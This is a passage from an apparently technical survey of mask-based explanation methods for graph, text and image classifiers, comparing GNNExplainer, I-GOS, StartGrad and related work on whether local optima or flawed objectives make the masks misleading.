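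For the artificial datasets, Ying and colleagues set the explanation's size limit to the true size of the motif, which someone explaining a real prediction would not know. They then searched for the highest threshold that left at least that many elements and kept the connected piece containing the explained node. The AUC needs no threshold, so the size limit mainly affects the subgraphs they extracted and displayed. The experiments don't show how good those subgraphs would look with a wrong limit. On real datasets, they fixed the limit at 10.

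They also did not report how much the scores varied over repeated runs, but two later comparisons did. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) ran each method with ten random seeds, and *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also gives standard deviations.

| GNNExplainer's AUC | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
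|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* | 0.851 ± 0.003 | 0.509 ± 0.004 | 0.573 ± 0.003 |
| *DAG Matters!* | 0.742 ± 0.006 | 0.540 ± 0.017 | 0.714 ± 0.002 |

Repeated runs within one comparison give similar average scores, which suggests that the average does not depend on a lucky starting mask, although the mask for a single node can still change from run to run. Scores differ far more between comparisons, and on Tree-Cycles both later scores are close to that of a random ranking. The trained GNN and the details of the implementation therefore seem to matter more than the seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, found much larger variation between seeds when they used GNNExplainer to rate node features instead of edges,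 even though their classifiers were perfectly accurate. The seed may have altered the trained classifier as well as the starting mask, so gradient descent on the mask did not necessarily cause this variation.

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) disputes the quality of GNNExplainer's masks. In its examples, GNNExplainer misses some motif edges. It also questions the original paper's most prominent real example, a dataset of molecules, some of which cause mutations. Ying and colleagues considered GNNExplainer successful because it marked carbon rings and two chemical groups, but the rings occur both in molecules that cause mutations and in those that don't, so they do not distinguish the two. The paper attributes GNNExplainer's problems to learning the mask for each case separately. It proposes PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks for many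 predictions and scores up to 13.0% higher on node classification.

This criticism is compatible with the view that gradient descent does well enough, because PGExplainer also uses gradient descent on a non-convex loss. PGExplainer also doesn't consistently outperform GNNExplainer. *DAG Matters!* reports that it scores 0.673 on Tree-Grid, below GNNExplainer. It is also unclear whether giving up soft masks would help. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) warns that methods that choose a binary mask greedily, one element at a time, may also stop at a local optimum.

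Some support comes from a test that needs no planted answer. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) ranks a node's neighbours by importance and tracks how well the original prediction holds up as they are removed. If the ranking is right, the prediction should hold up longer when the least important neighbours are removed first. With GNNExplainer's rankings it did in all 12 settings, though in two of them the difference in area under the curve was only 0.01 or 0.02. GNNExplainer was the best of the methods compared, both for networks with self-loops, in which each node also sends a message to itself, and for those without. This test is closer to a test of faithfulness than agreement with a motif is, because it measures how removing neighbours changes the network's output.

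### When every slope keeps its sign

None of these scores explains why gradient descent should succeed on a non-convex loss. The fullest explanation comes from He and colleagues, who look at how a single edge affects the score.

For a GNN that chooses between two classes, let z be its score for the predicted class, so that its confidence is σ(z) and the prediction term of the loss is −log σ(z). Their Proposition 4.2 states that, with every mask entry except m held fixed, the best value of m is 1 if z rises with m over the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0 if z falls over the whole range.

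The proof is short. By the chain rule,

slope of the loss with respect to m = −(1 − σ(z)) × (slope of z with respect to m)

and 1 − σ(z) is always positive. If z keeps rising, the loss keeps falling, so its lowest point is at m = 1. If z keeps falling, the loss keeps rising, and its lowest point is at m = 0. The curve of z may bend in any way, as long as it never turns round. He and colleagues prove this for one edge at a time, and they caution that the analysis may miss dependencies between edges that gradient descent adjusts together.

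A stronger assumption extends the result to all the edges. Suppose that each partial derivative of the total loss, penalties included, is either positive everywhere or negative everywhere on the box of masks with entries from 0 to 1. Let c be the mask with a 1 wherever the derivative is negative and a 0 wherever it is positive. In any other mask, moving an entry that differs from c towards its value in c steadily lowers the loss, so no other mask can be a local minimum. Moving all the differing entries in this way, one at a time, leads to c, so c is also the best mask.

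Gradient descent reaches this corner from any start. Suppose every slope has a size of at least δ and the program cuts entries off at 0 and 1. Each update then moves an entry towards its corner value by at least δ times the step size, until it arrives. With δ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, no entry needs more than 100 updates. (If the program uses a sigmoid instead, the entries approach the corner without reaching it.)

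Gradient descent can find the minimum of an objective that isn't convex. Take F = −(m₁ + m₂ + m₁m₂), where both mask values lie between 0 and 1. F is 0 at (0, 0) and −3 at (1, 1). Halfway between these points it is −1.25, which is above the −1.5 on the straight line connecting them, so F is not convex. But its slopes, −(1 + m₂) and −(1 + m₁), are negative over the whole range, so gradient descent always ends at the minimum, (1, 1).

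Checking each edge on its own, with the others present, is not enough to show that gradient descent will keep it. Suppose the score is z = 4m₁m₂ − m₁ − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the mask entries for two edges. When one entry is 1, increasing the other raises the score at a constant rate of 3, so both edges pass the single-edge test. When one entry is 0, increasing the other lowers the score at a rate of 1. The loss −log σ(z) therefore has local minima at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If both entries start at the same value below 0.25, gradient descent removes both edges, although keeping them gives a higher score.

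The penalties can also break the condition. In the earlier example of a bird that the model recognises only from its head and breast together, the size penalty makes the empty mask a local minimum. The entropy penalty breaks the condition for every edge, since its slope is very positive near 0 and very negative near 1.

If the other terms keep their sign, the entropy penalty does no harm to an entry that starts at 0.5, but if an entry starts slightly on the wrong side, the other terms must pull hard enough to overcome the penalty. In a four-edge graph with the default penalty weight of 1, an entry that starts at 0.45 but belongs at 1 rises only if the other terms pull it up with a strength of more than 0.05. In a thousand-edge graph, a pull of 0.0002 is enough.

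A convex loss can fail the sign condition, so the condition is not a weaker form of convexity. In the earlier convex example with weights 3, 1 and −2, the slope for the second part changes sign, from −0.4 at the empty mask to about +0.05 once the first part is fully present. Gradient descent is still safe there because the loss is convex.

### How often the condition holds

If GNNExplainer mostly follows the sign of the slopes, a much simpler rule should give nearly the same mask. This rule, which He and colleagues call Positive Gradients, computes the slope of the prediction with respect to each edge on the full graph and keeps the edges where the slope is positive. They compared the two masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one mask is a multiple of the other and 0 when no edge has a positive value in both.

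Their first task uses a one-layer linear network, the case the theory covers best. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest grey. The network learned to predict perfectly whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. They switched off the entropy penalty, set the size penalty to 0.001 and used a large learning rate so that GNNExplainer would converge. Grey neighbours have slopes very close to zero, and the size penalty pushes their mask entries down, so the simple rule likewise kept only edges with slopes above 0.001. The average similarity was 0.998, both in this task and in a version with three colours.

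The second task, infection, is harder. A four-layer ReLU network predicts the number of steps between a node and the nearest infected one in random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. The network was again perfectly accurate, and the average similarity was 0.847 (standard deviation 0.067).

This second figure is less impressive because a mask with the same value on every edge already has a cosine similarity of √p with a rule that keeps a share p of the edges, or 0.77 if the rule keeps 60% of them. He et al. ran GNNExplainer for 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.003 on this task. With Adam-sized steps, that again shifts each adjusted number by only about 0.3, so many entries may have stayed near their starting values. This could partly explain a high similarity to Positive Gradients.

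He et al. tested this more directly by measuring the slopes themselves. They trained three common types of GNN, with one to five layers, on eight real datasets. They then lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the slope of the prediction changed sign. In node classification, on citation and web-page networks, the slope changed sign for only a small percentage of edges, with slightly more in the more non-linear GNNs. In graph classification, on molecules, proteins and sentences, it changed sign for almost all edges.

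The node-classification result supports Ying and colleagues, because all four of their planted-motif datasets are also node-classification tasks. It doesn't establish the condition for all edges at once, which covers every combination of weights and the total loss, including its penalties.

In most of the graph classification networks, more slopes went from positive at full weight to negative at a lower weight than the other way round. If such a slope changes sign once, the score is lowest somewhere in between, so the loss peaks there and has a minimum at each end. Even one such edge gives gradient descent two places to stop, and the starting value can determine which it reaches. A slope that changes the other way produces a single minimum in between. He and colleagues point out that the penalties for size and entropy may still lead GNNExplainer to keep edges whose slope is positive at full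 weight and discard the others, which would explain why its masks continue to resemble Positive Gradients. But the theorem no longer explains why those masks would be good.

### A safe mask may add little to the gradient

The same theorem that makes gradient descent safe also limits how much information the mask can provide. If every slope keeps its sign, the best mask has a 1 for each edge whose slope has one sign and a 0 for each edge whose slope has the other. With a negligible size penalty, one backward pass through the network gives the same answer as hundreds of updates. Ying and colleagues had rejected gradients as unsuitable for graphs, partly because a slope can be very large over only a very small interval. Learning a mask can improve on using the slope at full weight because it explores the rest of the range, but the potential improvement is greatest where slopes change sign, and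 the theorem's guarantee does not hold there.

The mask also loses the size of each effect. An edge that raises the score by 3 and one that raises it by 0.5 both end at 1. He and colleagues suggest that this may be why plain gradients outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets. Losing the sizes also complicates the motif scores, because edges tied at 1 can't be ranked. Any order among the kept edges has to come from mask entries that are still changing when the program stops, or from losses that do not meet the condition.

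The mask also omits evidence against the prediction. In the colour task, suppose a node has three red neighbours, one blue neighbour and several grey ones, and the network predicts red. GNNExplainer keeps the red links and sets the rest to zero, so a reader cannot tell that the blue link counted against the prediction while the grey links had no effect.

He and colleagues fixed this for two-class problems by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as the target. The second mask keeps the blue link. Subtracting it from the first gives positive values for red links, negative values for blue ones and values near zero for grey ones. The result had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw slopes. This recovers the missing information, but it requires two optimisations to approximate what the gradient already gives.

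With a larger size penalty, the mask can show which parts of the input are enough for the prediction, which the slopes' signs alone do not show. In the convex example with weights 3, 1 and −2, Positive Gradients would keep the first two parts, but the best mask keeps only the first because the model is already confident without the second.

### Film reviews and photographs

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023; posted again in 2025) describes MaRC, a successful method outside graphs. MaRC learns a soft mask over the words of a text, using the token that pads short texts as the replacement. It combines a size penalty with the preservation and deletion objectives, which Fong and Vedaldi had kept separate. Each word's parameter also influences its neighbours' mask values, and the loss rewards a wide influence, so the mask tends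 to select whole phrases.

Brinner and Zarrieß found an optimiser with momentum, such as Adam, to be "key for avoiding local optima". Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next step, which can move the search past a shallow local optimum. They also add random noise to the masked text and randomly set some mask values to 0 or 1. They do not compare optimisers or report how close the final losses come to the best ones, so their evidence for momentum is the quality of the resulting masks.

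For the main experiment they trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, without showing it the passages people had marked as evidence. It reached 96.5% accuracy. They measured agreement with people by comparing MaRC's masks with human annotations from the ERASER benchmark, and faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged over selections of 5% to 95% of the words. In the table, word overlap is the F1 score, which balances the share of selected words that people had marked against the share of marked words that the method selected.

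| Method | Word overlap (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the reward for wide influence | 0.447 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

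(Occlusion hides a few words at a time. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank text to the full one. Shapley sampling inserts the words in random orders and credits each with the average change it causes.)

MaRC's explanations agreed best with what people marked, and its lead was larger for whole passages, where it scored 0.163 against 0.125 for occlusion. Some of this agreement was by design, because Brinner and Zarrieß chose the settings by how coherent the explanations looked, and MaRC's reward for wide influence favours the continuous passages that people tend to mark. Without that reward, agreement fell but comprehensiveness rose slightly.

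MaRC did well on faithfulness, but Shapley sampling beat it on both scores, by a wide margin on comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising, since Shapley sampling measures almost the same thing as the two scores. But MaRC's loss is also close to these scores, so this cannot be the whole explanation. One difference is that MaRC looks for a single good mask, while the scores test the ranking at 19 sizes. Gradient descent may also have stopped at a poor local minimum. The reward for wide influence explains little of the gap, because removing it raises comprehensiveness only from 0.518 to 0.535, compared with 0.728 for Shapley sampling.

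On 500 photographs, MaRC had the best (lowest) sufficiency scores of all the methods tested, with 0.196 for a convolutional network and 0.139 for a vision transformer. Fong and Vedaldi's earlier learned mask scored 0.260 and 0.174. Several methods beat MaRC on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.641 on both networks, while MaRC scored 0.612 and 0.596. MaRC takes about a minute per photograph and two to three minutes per review.

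## The case that local optima spoil the explanation

Neither Ying and colleagues nor Brinner and Zarrieß reported how far their final losses were from the lowest achievable ones. One way to check without trying every mask is to minimise the same loss with a different method and see whether the result is lower. Qi and colleagues did this for Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective. Their method, I-GOS, reached a lower loss than plain gradient descent at every penalty setting they compared.

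Two of their photographs show what a bad local optimum could do to an explanation. Fong and Vedaldi's method marked a person in a photograph labelled "yawl" (a sailing boat) and grass in one labelled "impala". The location alone does not prove that the optimisation failed, because the classifier may have used the person or the grass, as it used the road to help recognise a car. To call the mask a bad optimum, one has to show that another mask would have given a lower loss.

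### Averaging gradients on the way to a blank image

In the deletion loss, the classifier's score on the masked image is close to its minimum when every mask entry is 0, which replaces the whole photograph with a heavily blurred copy. A mask that nearly minimizes this term is therefore known in advance, although the penalty rules it out as an explanation. Plain gradient descent does not use this information, because it follows only the slope at the current mask.

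I-GOS starts with every mask entry at 1. In each update, it scales the current mask m by about 20 factors, from 0.05 to 1, and computes the gradient of the score at each scaled mask, adding new random noise to the photograph each time. It averages these gradients and adds the ordinary gradient of the size and smoothness penalties. The sum, g, replaces the gradient in the update.

A one-part example shows how this can help. Suppose the score is 0.9 at m = 1, falls to 0.5 at m = 0.7, rises to 0.6 at m = 0.5 and falls to 0 at m = 0, with straight lines in between. With a penalty of 0.1(1 − m), plain descent from m = 1 stops at 0.7, where the loss is 0.53, although the loss at 0 is 0.1. With many faded copies, the average slope approaches the slope of the straight line from the blank image to the current point. At m = 0.7 this is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The penalty's slope is −0.1, so g is 0.61, and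 a step of size 1 takes m past the bump at 0.5 to 0.09, where the loss is 0.19.

With many parts, the dot product of the average gradient and m is approximately the score at m minus the score on the blank image. As long as that difference is positive, a step against the average gradient moves partly towards the blank image, even at a mask where the ordinary gradient is zero.

Averaging makes each gradient about 20 times as expensive, so I-GOS chooses the step size by line search to get more out of each one. It starts with a large step size α and shrinks it until

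loss(m − αg) − loss(m) ≤ −0.0001 · α · ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g. If ‖g‖² is 4 and α is 1, for instance, the loss must fall by at least 0.0004. The program cuts off any entry that leaves the range from 0 to 1. I-GOS needed 13 updates on average, while plain descent was allowed up to 500. For a full-resolution mask on ResNet50, a common image classifier, it took 6 seconds per image and plain descent took 17.

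Qi and colleagues say that they cannot prove convergence. The standard proofs for line search require a direction in which the loss initially falls, and g may point uphill at the current mask because it averages over fainter ones. If no step size in the allowed range passes the test, the program takes the smallest one anyway, so the loss can rise. They do prove that for a quadratic function with its minimum at the blank image, the average over 20 copies points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient, at 21/40 of its size. But such a function is convex, so it has no poor local minimum to avoid. They never saw I-GOS diverge, though it still sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

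*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same research team, describes I-GOS as minimising the score at several points along the path at once. On this reading, the chain rule multiplies each faded copy's gradient by its fading factor, and the average becomes the exact gradient of a new loss, the mean score over the faded copies plus the penalty. If that loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, gradient descent approaches a point where the loss has zero slope. This guarantee covers only the new loss, and I-GOS then differs from plain descent in both what it minimises and how.

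In *Saliency As A Schedule*, Singh and Namboodiri dispute the choice of path. They object that fading a mask blurs the whole image a little instead of removing regions, and that the path stops at the current mask instead of continuing to the full image. They learn a ranking of the pixels, derive 20 masks of evenly increasing area from it, and optimise the classifier's score over all of them together, so they don't need a size penalty. Across three datasets of small images and two networks, their method had the best difference between insertion and deletion scores in five of six cases. The numerical comparison did not include I-GOS, so it doesn't show whether their path is better.

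### The final losses

The most direct evidence for the local-optimum view comes from a comparison of two methods on VGG19, an older image classifier, with 28 by 28 masks. Both methods minimised the same loss at three penalty settings. The table gives each setting as two numbers, the weight on size followed by the weight on smoothness.

| Penalty weights | Loss, I-GOS | Loss, plain descent | Insertion, I-GOS | Insertion, plain descent |
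|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.335 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.374 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.531 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.610 | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.521 |

Plain descent clearly missed better masks, but a larger gap in loss did not mean a larger gap in insertion score. At the weakest penalty, I-GOS reduced the loss by a third, but the insertion scores differed by only 0.008. At the strongest penalty, the loss gap was the smallest of the three, but the insertion gap was the largest, at 0.049.

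At full resolution (224 by 224), I-GOS scored better than plain descent on both insertion and deletion on 5,000 photographs, with each method using its own best penalty weights. On VGG19, I-GOS scored 0.525 for insertion and 0.034 for deletion, while plain descent scored 0.416 and 0.048. On ResNet50, I-GOS scored 0.585 for insertion and 0.042 for deletion, while plain descent scored 0.496 and 0.047.

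The path to the blank image may not explain the full-resolution gain. When Qi and colleagues ran I-GOS on VGG19 without the random noise, insertion fell to 0.419, about the same as plain descent, and deletion rose to 0.056, which was worse. They had added the noise to prevent adversarial masks, but it may also smooth out small bumps in the loss. With 28 by 28 masks, I-GOS kept most of its advantage without noise, scoring 0.563 for insertion against 0.534 for plain descent. The evidence that a better search direction helps is therefore stronger for coarse masks than for fine ones. The line search also contributed, since using a fixed step size instead lowered insertion from 0.525 to 0.502 at full resolution and from 0.570 to 0.540 at 28 by 28.

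I-GOS usually failed when the classifier's confidence was below 0.01 or its prediction was wrong. In one such failure, I-GOS found an adversarial mask, and the insertion curve stayed flat until nearly all the pixels had been restored.

These experiments date from 2020 and cover two convolutional networks. A successor, *iGOS++* (2020), notes that earlier work optimised masks only by removing evidence. According to the retrospective, I-GOS tended to find masks that broke up an important feature without covering all of it. Removing the marked pixels then lowered the classifier's confidence, but inputting only those pixels did not restore it. iGOS++ therefore combines the deletion objective with a preservation objective. It also adds a smoothness penalty that is strongest where neighbouring pixels have similar colours, which discourages the mask from changing in the middle of an object.

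With iGOS++, the insertion score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 entries, and from 0.66 to 0.73 for masks of 7 by 7. At full resolution, this gain is larger than I-GOS's gain over plain descent. iGOS++ kept the integrated gradients and changed the objective, so its success is weaker evidence about local optima than its name suggests. The retrospective still attributes the poor results of optimisation at very low resolution, where a discrete search did better, to non-convexity.

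### Starting from the gradient

If plain gradient descent stops at a local optimum near its starting point, a better starting point should help. Uendes and colleagues say that mask methods usually start every entry at 1 for images and at 0.5 for time series. Their alternative, StartGrad, computes how steeply the predicted class's probability changes with each part of the unmasked input, ignores the sign, and replaces each slope with its rank, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Slopes of 0.02, −3, 0.1 and 0.5 would give starting entries of 0, 1, 0.33 and 0.67. They use ranks because a few slopes are usually far larger than the rest. Dividing by the largest slope instead would give 0.01, 1, 0.03 and 0.17, so most parts would start almost fully removed.

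The StartGrad paper offers two propositions about the preservation loss at the start of the search. One is that StartGrad's initial mask has an expected loss no higher than that of a mask with entries drawn at random between 0 and 1. Both masks have the same average entry, so their size penalties are equal, but StartGrad ranks the input by gradient and keeps more of the parts with large gradients, whose removal should change the prediction most. The proof treats the model as linear near the input, but a mask with an average entry of 0.5 replaces about half the image, which is a large change.

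The argument also holds only if the replacement changes different parts by similar amounts, a condition missing from the proposition. Suppose two parts have slopes 2 and 1, and the replacement lowers the first by 0.1 and the second by 1. Removing the first part lowers the output by 0.2, and removing the second lowers it by 1. StartGrad keeps the first and removes the second, which gives an error of 1, whereas a random start has an average error of 0.6.

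The other proposition compares StartGrad with a start at all 1s. The all-1s start leaves the image unchanged, so its loss is only the size penalty, λd for d parts. StartGrad's ranked start has an average size penalty of λd/2, and its error on a single class probability is at most 1. Its loss is therefore no higher than that of the all-1s start whenever λ is at least 2/d, which is about 0.00003 for an image with 65,536 pixels. The same holds for a random start, so this result does not depend on the gradients. If the program averages the size penalty over the parts instead of summing it, λ must be at least 2. Neither proposition establishes where the search will end.

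For images, Uendes and colleagues scored each mask by dividing the share of the original class probability it preserved by the share of the image it kept. A mask that preserves 80% of the probability with 2% of the image scores 40. They tested three kinds of mask on 500 photographs with ResNet18: pixel masks, as in Fong and Vedaldi's method; WaveletX, which masks components of the image at different scales; and ShearletX, which separates the components by direction as well as scale. The table gives StartGrad's median advantage over the other two starts.

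| Method | Over all 1s, step 50 | Over all 1s, step 300 | Over random, step 50 | Over random, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | 2.09 | 0.33 (not significant) | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| WaveletX | 2.55 | 0.11 (not significant) | 2.35 | 5.20 |
| ShearletX | 52.91 | 236.37 | 58.65 | 208.74 |

For the first two methods, StartGrad mostly saved time, since the usual start at all 1s reached about the same final scores. On VGG16, though, StartGrad's advantage of 1.65 for the pixel mask was still significant at step 300. With ShearletX, the difference was large and grew during the run. StartGrad needed about 45 steps to match the typical score that the usual start reached in 300.

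This doesn't prove that ShearletX had been stuck in a local minimum. Even with StartGrad, its typical score rose from 217 at step 50 to 360 at step 100 and 481 at step 300, so the runs may have needed more time. Uendes and colleagues also tested reversed ranks, giving the steepest parts of the image the lowest starting values. WaveletX then scored worse and struggled to recover, but the same doubt applies. Randomly shuffled ranks did about as well as an ordinary random start.

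The time-series tests used artificial data in which the relevant features are known. The mask method, ExtremalMask, learns both the mask and the values that replace masked features. Precision is the share of marked features that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that the mask marks. Both were averaged over thresholds. On a dataset whose relevant feature switches over time, StartGrad reached a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.805 after 50 steps of preservation, while the usual start at 0.5 reached 0.849 and 0.746. The results after 500 steps were as follows.

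| Start | Precision, preservation | Recall, preservation | Precision, deletion | Recall, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.748 | 0.932 | 0.629 |
| All 1s | 0.986 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.547 |
| StartGrad | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.948 | 0.628 |

The starting point made almost no difference to the final result with preservation, but with deletion the start at all 1s finished well behind the other two. Its precision had barely changed since step 300, which looks like a poor local optimum, although the mask's entries were still moving towards 0 and 1, so the search had not quite finished. On the other artificial dataset, the start at all 1s caught up with StartGrad under both objectives. How much the starting point matters therefore depends on the objective and the data, even for one method.

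### Newer work on starts and optimisers

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, try to make the search easier by replacing the pixel mask with a single smooth outline, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust. A sum of waves sets how far the outline extends from a centre in each direction, and with ten waves there are only 23 numbers. The method also gradually changes the sharpness of the boundary during the search, a form of annealing. When the boundary is very sharp, only pixels close to the outline affect the gradient, whereas a softer boundary lets pixels further away affect it too.

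When they started the outline at nine points spread across an image, it always ended around the same object, but they note that starts closer to the main evidence converge faster and are less prone to local optima, especially for irregular shapes. The smaller search space did not consistently make the explanations more faithful. In a test that compares each region's importance with the drop in prediction when it is removed, the outline did worse than an earlier pixel mask on a ResNet-50 (0.050 against 0.091) but better on DINO, a network trained without labels (0.045 against −0.052).

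A good starting mask can also bring in information unrelated to the model. *SSplain* (2025) explains classifiers of eye photographs for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of premature babies. It uses an optimiser called ADMM, which handles the loss and the constraints in alternating steps, and sets the starting mask from the brightness of the pixels. After 50 iterations, this start gave sparser and smoother masks than a start at all 1s gave after 400. But brightness is a property of the photograph alone, so if the final mask depends on this start, some of what it marks may reflect the photograph and not the classifier's computation.

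The starting point affects greedy search too. To avoid missing useful combinations of regions, Gu and colleagues first sample many sets of a fixed size, increasingly favouring regions that recur in the best sets. Greedy search then continues from the best set found. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on images and captions, this raised the average insertion score for correctly classified images from 0.843 to 0.868. A different start, built from pairs of larger regions, reduced the insertion score on ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.839.

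The best recent evidence against this case comes from Trędowicz and colleagues, who optimise a full pixel mask by gradient descent without annealing and report that the masks are stable across random starts. Each update applies random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the masked image, so the method minimises an average over many versions of the image. This may remove narrow local minima that exist for only one version. The stability suggests that the starting mask matters little here, but a search can also reach the same suboptimal mask from every start.

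### Lower loss and better explanations

I-GOS reached lower losses, which shows that plain gradient descent was suboptimal but not that its masks misdescribed the model. Suppose that, for the robin photograph, a search for the smallest sufficient region stops at the head, with a loss of −0.40, although the head and breast together would give −0.60. The explanation leaves out the breast, but the head does support the label. Similarly, if removing the person lowered the classifier's confidence in "yawl", the classifier did rely on the person to some extent, and the mask was incomplete but not false.

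Further optimisation can make the usual faithfulness scores worse. Uendes and colleagues tracked the insertion score minus the deletion score throughout the search on 100 photographs. For all three image methods and every starting point, this difference peaked after very few steps and then declined. They attribute the decline to the scores, which depend on a ranking of the pixels, whereas these methods are designed to produce a binary mask in which all kept pixels count equally. If they are right, the higher insertion scores of I-GOS are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those scores also come from ranking the entries of a learned mask.

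More convincing evidence would come from using a mask to make a new prediction about the model and then testing it. The iGOS++ team did this with a classifier that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The masks sometimes marked printed characters in the corner of the image. The team found that the classifier still diagnosed COVID-19 in an image that showed only a character and a blurred chest, and that removing such characters from the data made classifiers generalise much better. The mask had therefore identified something the model used. The team compared the mask with a coarse heatmap that highlighted only the chest, but not with a high-resolution mask from plain gradient descent, which might have found the characters too.

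## The case that the objective is at fault

A mask can mislead even when its loss is as low as possible. Take a linear classifier, for which the mask's loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Suppose 600 features each add 0.01 to the score for "robin", 400 each subtract 0.01, and a removed feature contributes nothing. The total score is 2, so the confidence in "robin" is 0.88. With a negligible size penalty, the best preservation mask keeps only the 600 supporting features, much as GNNExplainer kept only the red links in the colour task, and the confidence rises to 0.998. The best mask for "not a robin" keeps the other 400 features and gives that label a confidence of 0.98. A perfect optimiser would return both masks, although the classifier's confidence in "not a robin" is only 0.12 when it has all the features.

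On this view, the loss is the wrong thing to minimise. It measures only the output, so any mask that changes the output enough with a low penalty scores well.

### How a mask creates evidence

With images, a mask can also add evidence that neither the photograph nor the replacement contains. If a patch of clear sky has a brightness of 200 everywhere and the replacement is black, a mask that alternates between 1 and 0.9 from one column to the next turns the sky into stripes of 200 and 180. Image classifiers contain units that respond to edges and textures, so the stripes can change the prediction even though the mask removes no more than 10% of any pixel's brightness. A mask is adversarial if it changes the prediction by creating such misleading patterns rather than by removing or keeping the evidence the model used.

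Fong and Vedaldi found that their deletion objective strongly favoured such patterns. In one example, the mask contained swirls along the rim of a cup. The problem was worst with constant-colour and noise perturbations, because they create sharp contrasts more easily than blur does.

More broadly, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) point out in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that every way of removing evidence introduces some new evidence. Painting a region green may suggest grass and so raise the confidence in "giraffe", because giraffes often appear with grass. A finely patterned mask can introduce far more. In one of their examples, a classifier confidently recognises a tabby cat until a mask makes changes that a person can barely see, so the mask doesn't show which parts of the cat mattered.

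Preservation can fail in the same way. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) learned a mask for a photograph of a barn without a smoothness rule. The result was an artificial barn with edges that were not in the photograph.

Gradient descent finds these masks easily. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, optimise a whole series of masks that remove more and more of a photograph until only a neutral image, such as a blurred copy, is left. One of their scores is the average confidence along the way. The problem is not convex, but without smoothing, gradient descent often reached nearly perfect scores. They treat very high scores as a warning sign, because a series can score well by exploiting adversarial patterns. In a test on 100 photographs, they blurred the masks after each update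 and gradually widened the blur. The cluster of very high scores disappeared at a width of 5 pixels, and the masks agreed best with the annotated positions of objects at 7. (Such agreement measures plausibility, not faithfulness.)

### Better at the target, worse at the check

The clearest experiment comes from Qi and colleagues, who ran I-GOS on VGG19 with and without its smoothness penalty.

| Mask | Smoothness penalty | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
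|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | yes | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| 224 by 224 | no | 0.0308 | 0.3712 |
| 28 by 28 | yes | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| 28 by 28 | no | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |

I-GOS minimises the deletion objective, so the deletion score measures roughly what the method optimises, while the insertion score is a separate check. An adversarial mask can lower the classifier's confidence by altering irrelevant parts of the photograph, but showing the classifier only those parts should not bring the label back. At full resolution, dropping the penalty improved the deletion score by 8% but reduced the insertion score by 29%. If the search had merely stopped at a poor local minimum, both scores would probably have worsened, as they did when Qi and colleagues removed the random noise.

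The coarser masks lost only 9% of their insertion score, which fits the explanation, since a 28 by 28 mask cannot contain very fine patterns. But adversarial patterns may not account for the whole drop at full resolution. Without the penalty, the marked pixels are probably more scattered, and scattered pixels give a classifier less context than whole patches do. Qi and colleagues also use context to explain why coarse masks generally have higher insertion scores.

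Dabkowski and Gal propose a check that avoids masked images altogether. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, enlarge it and show it to the classifier. If the rectangle covers a share a of the image and the classifier's confidence is p, the score is

log(a) − log(p)

with a set to 0.05 if it is smaller. Lower is better. A rectangle that covers a fifth of the image and gives a confidence of 0.8 scores −1.39. The mask leaves no pattern on the crop, so it can't pass this test by drawing one.

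But a map can score well on the test without explaining anything. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) gave every photograph the same map, a bright spot in the centre. It scored −0.97, better than the −0.85 of Dabkowski and Gal's own method (lower is better). The map does not depend on the photograph or the classifier, but photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, where the spot is.

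### Remedies and what they assume

The usual remedies restrict the masks or masked images that the search can produce, and each relies on an assumption about what real evidence looks like.

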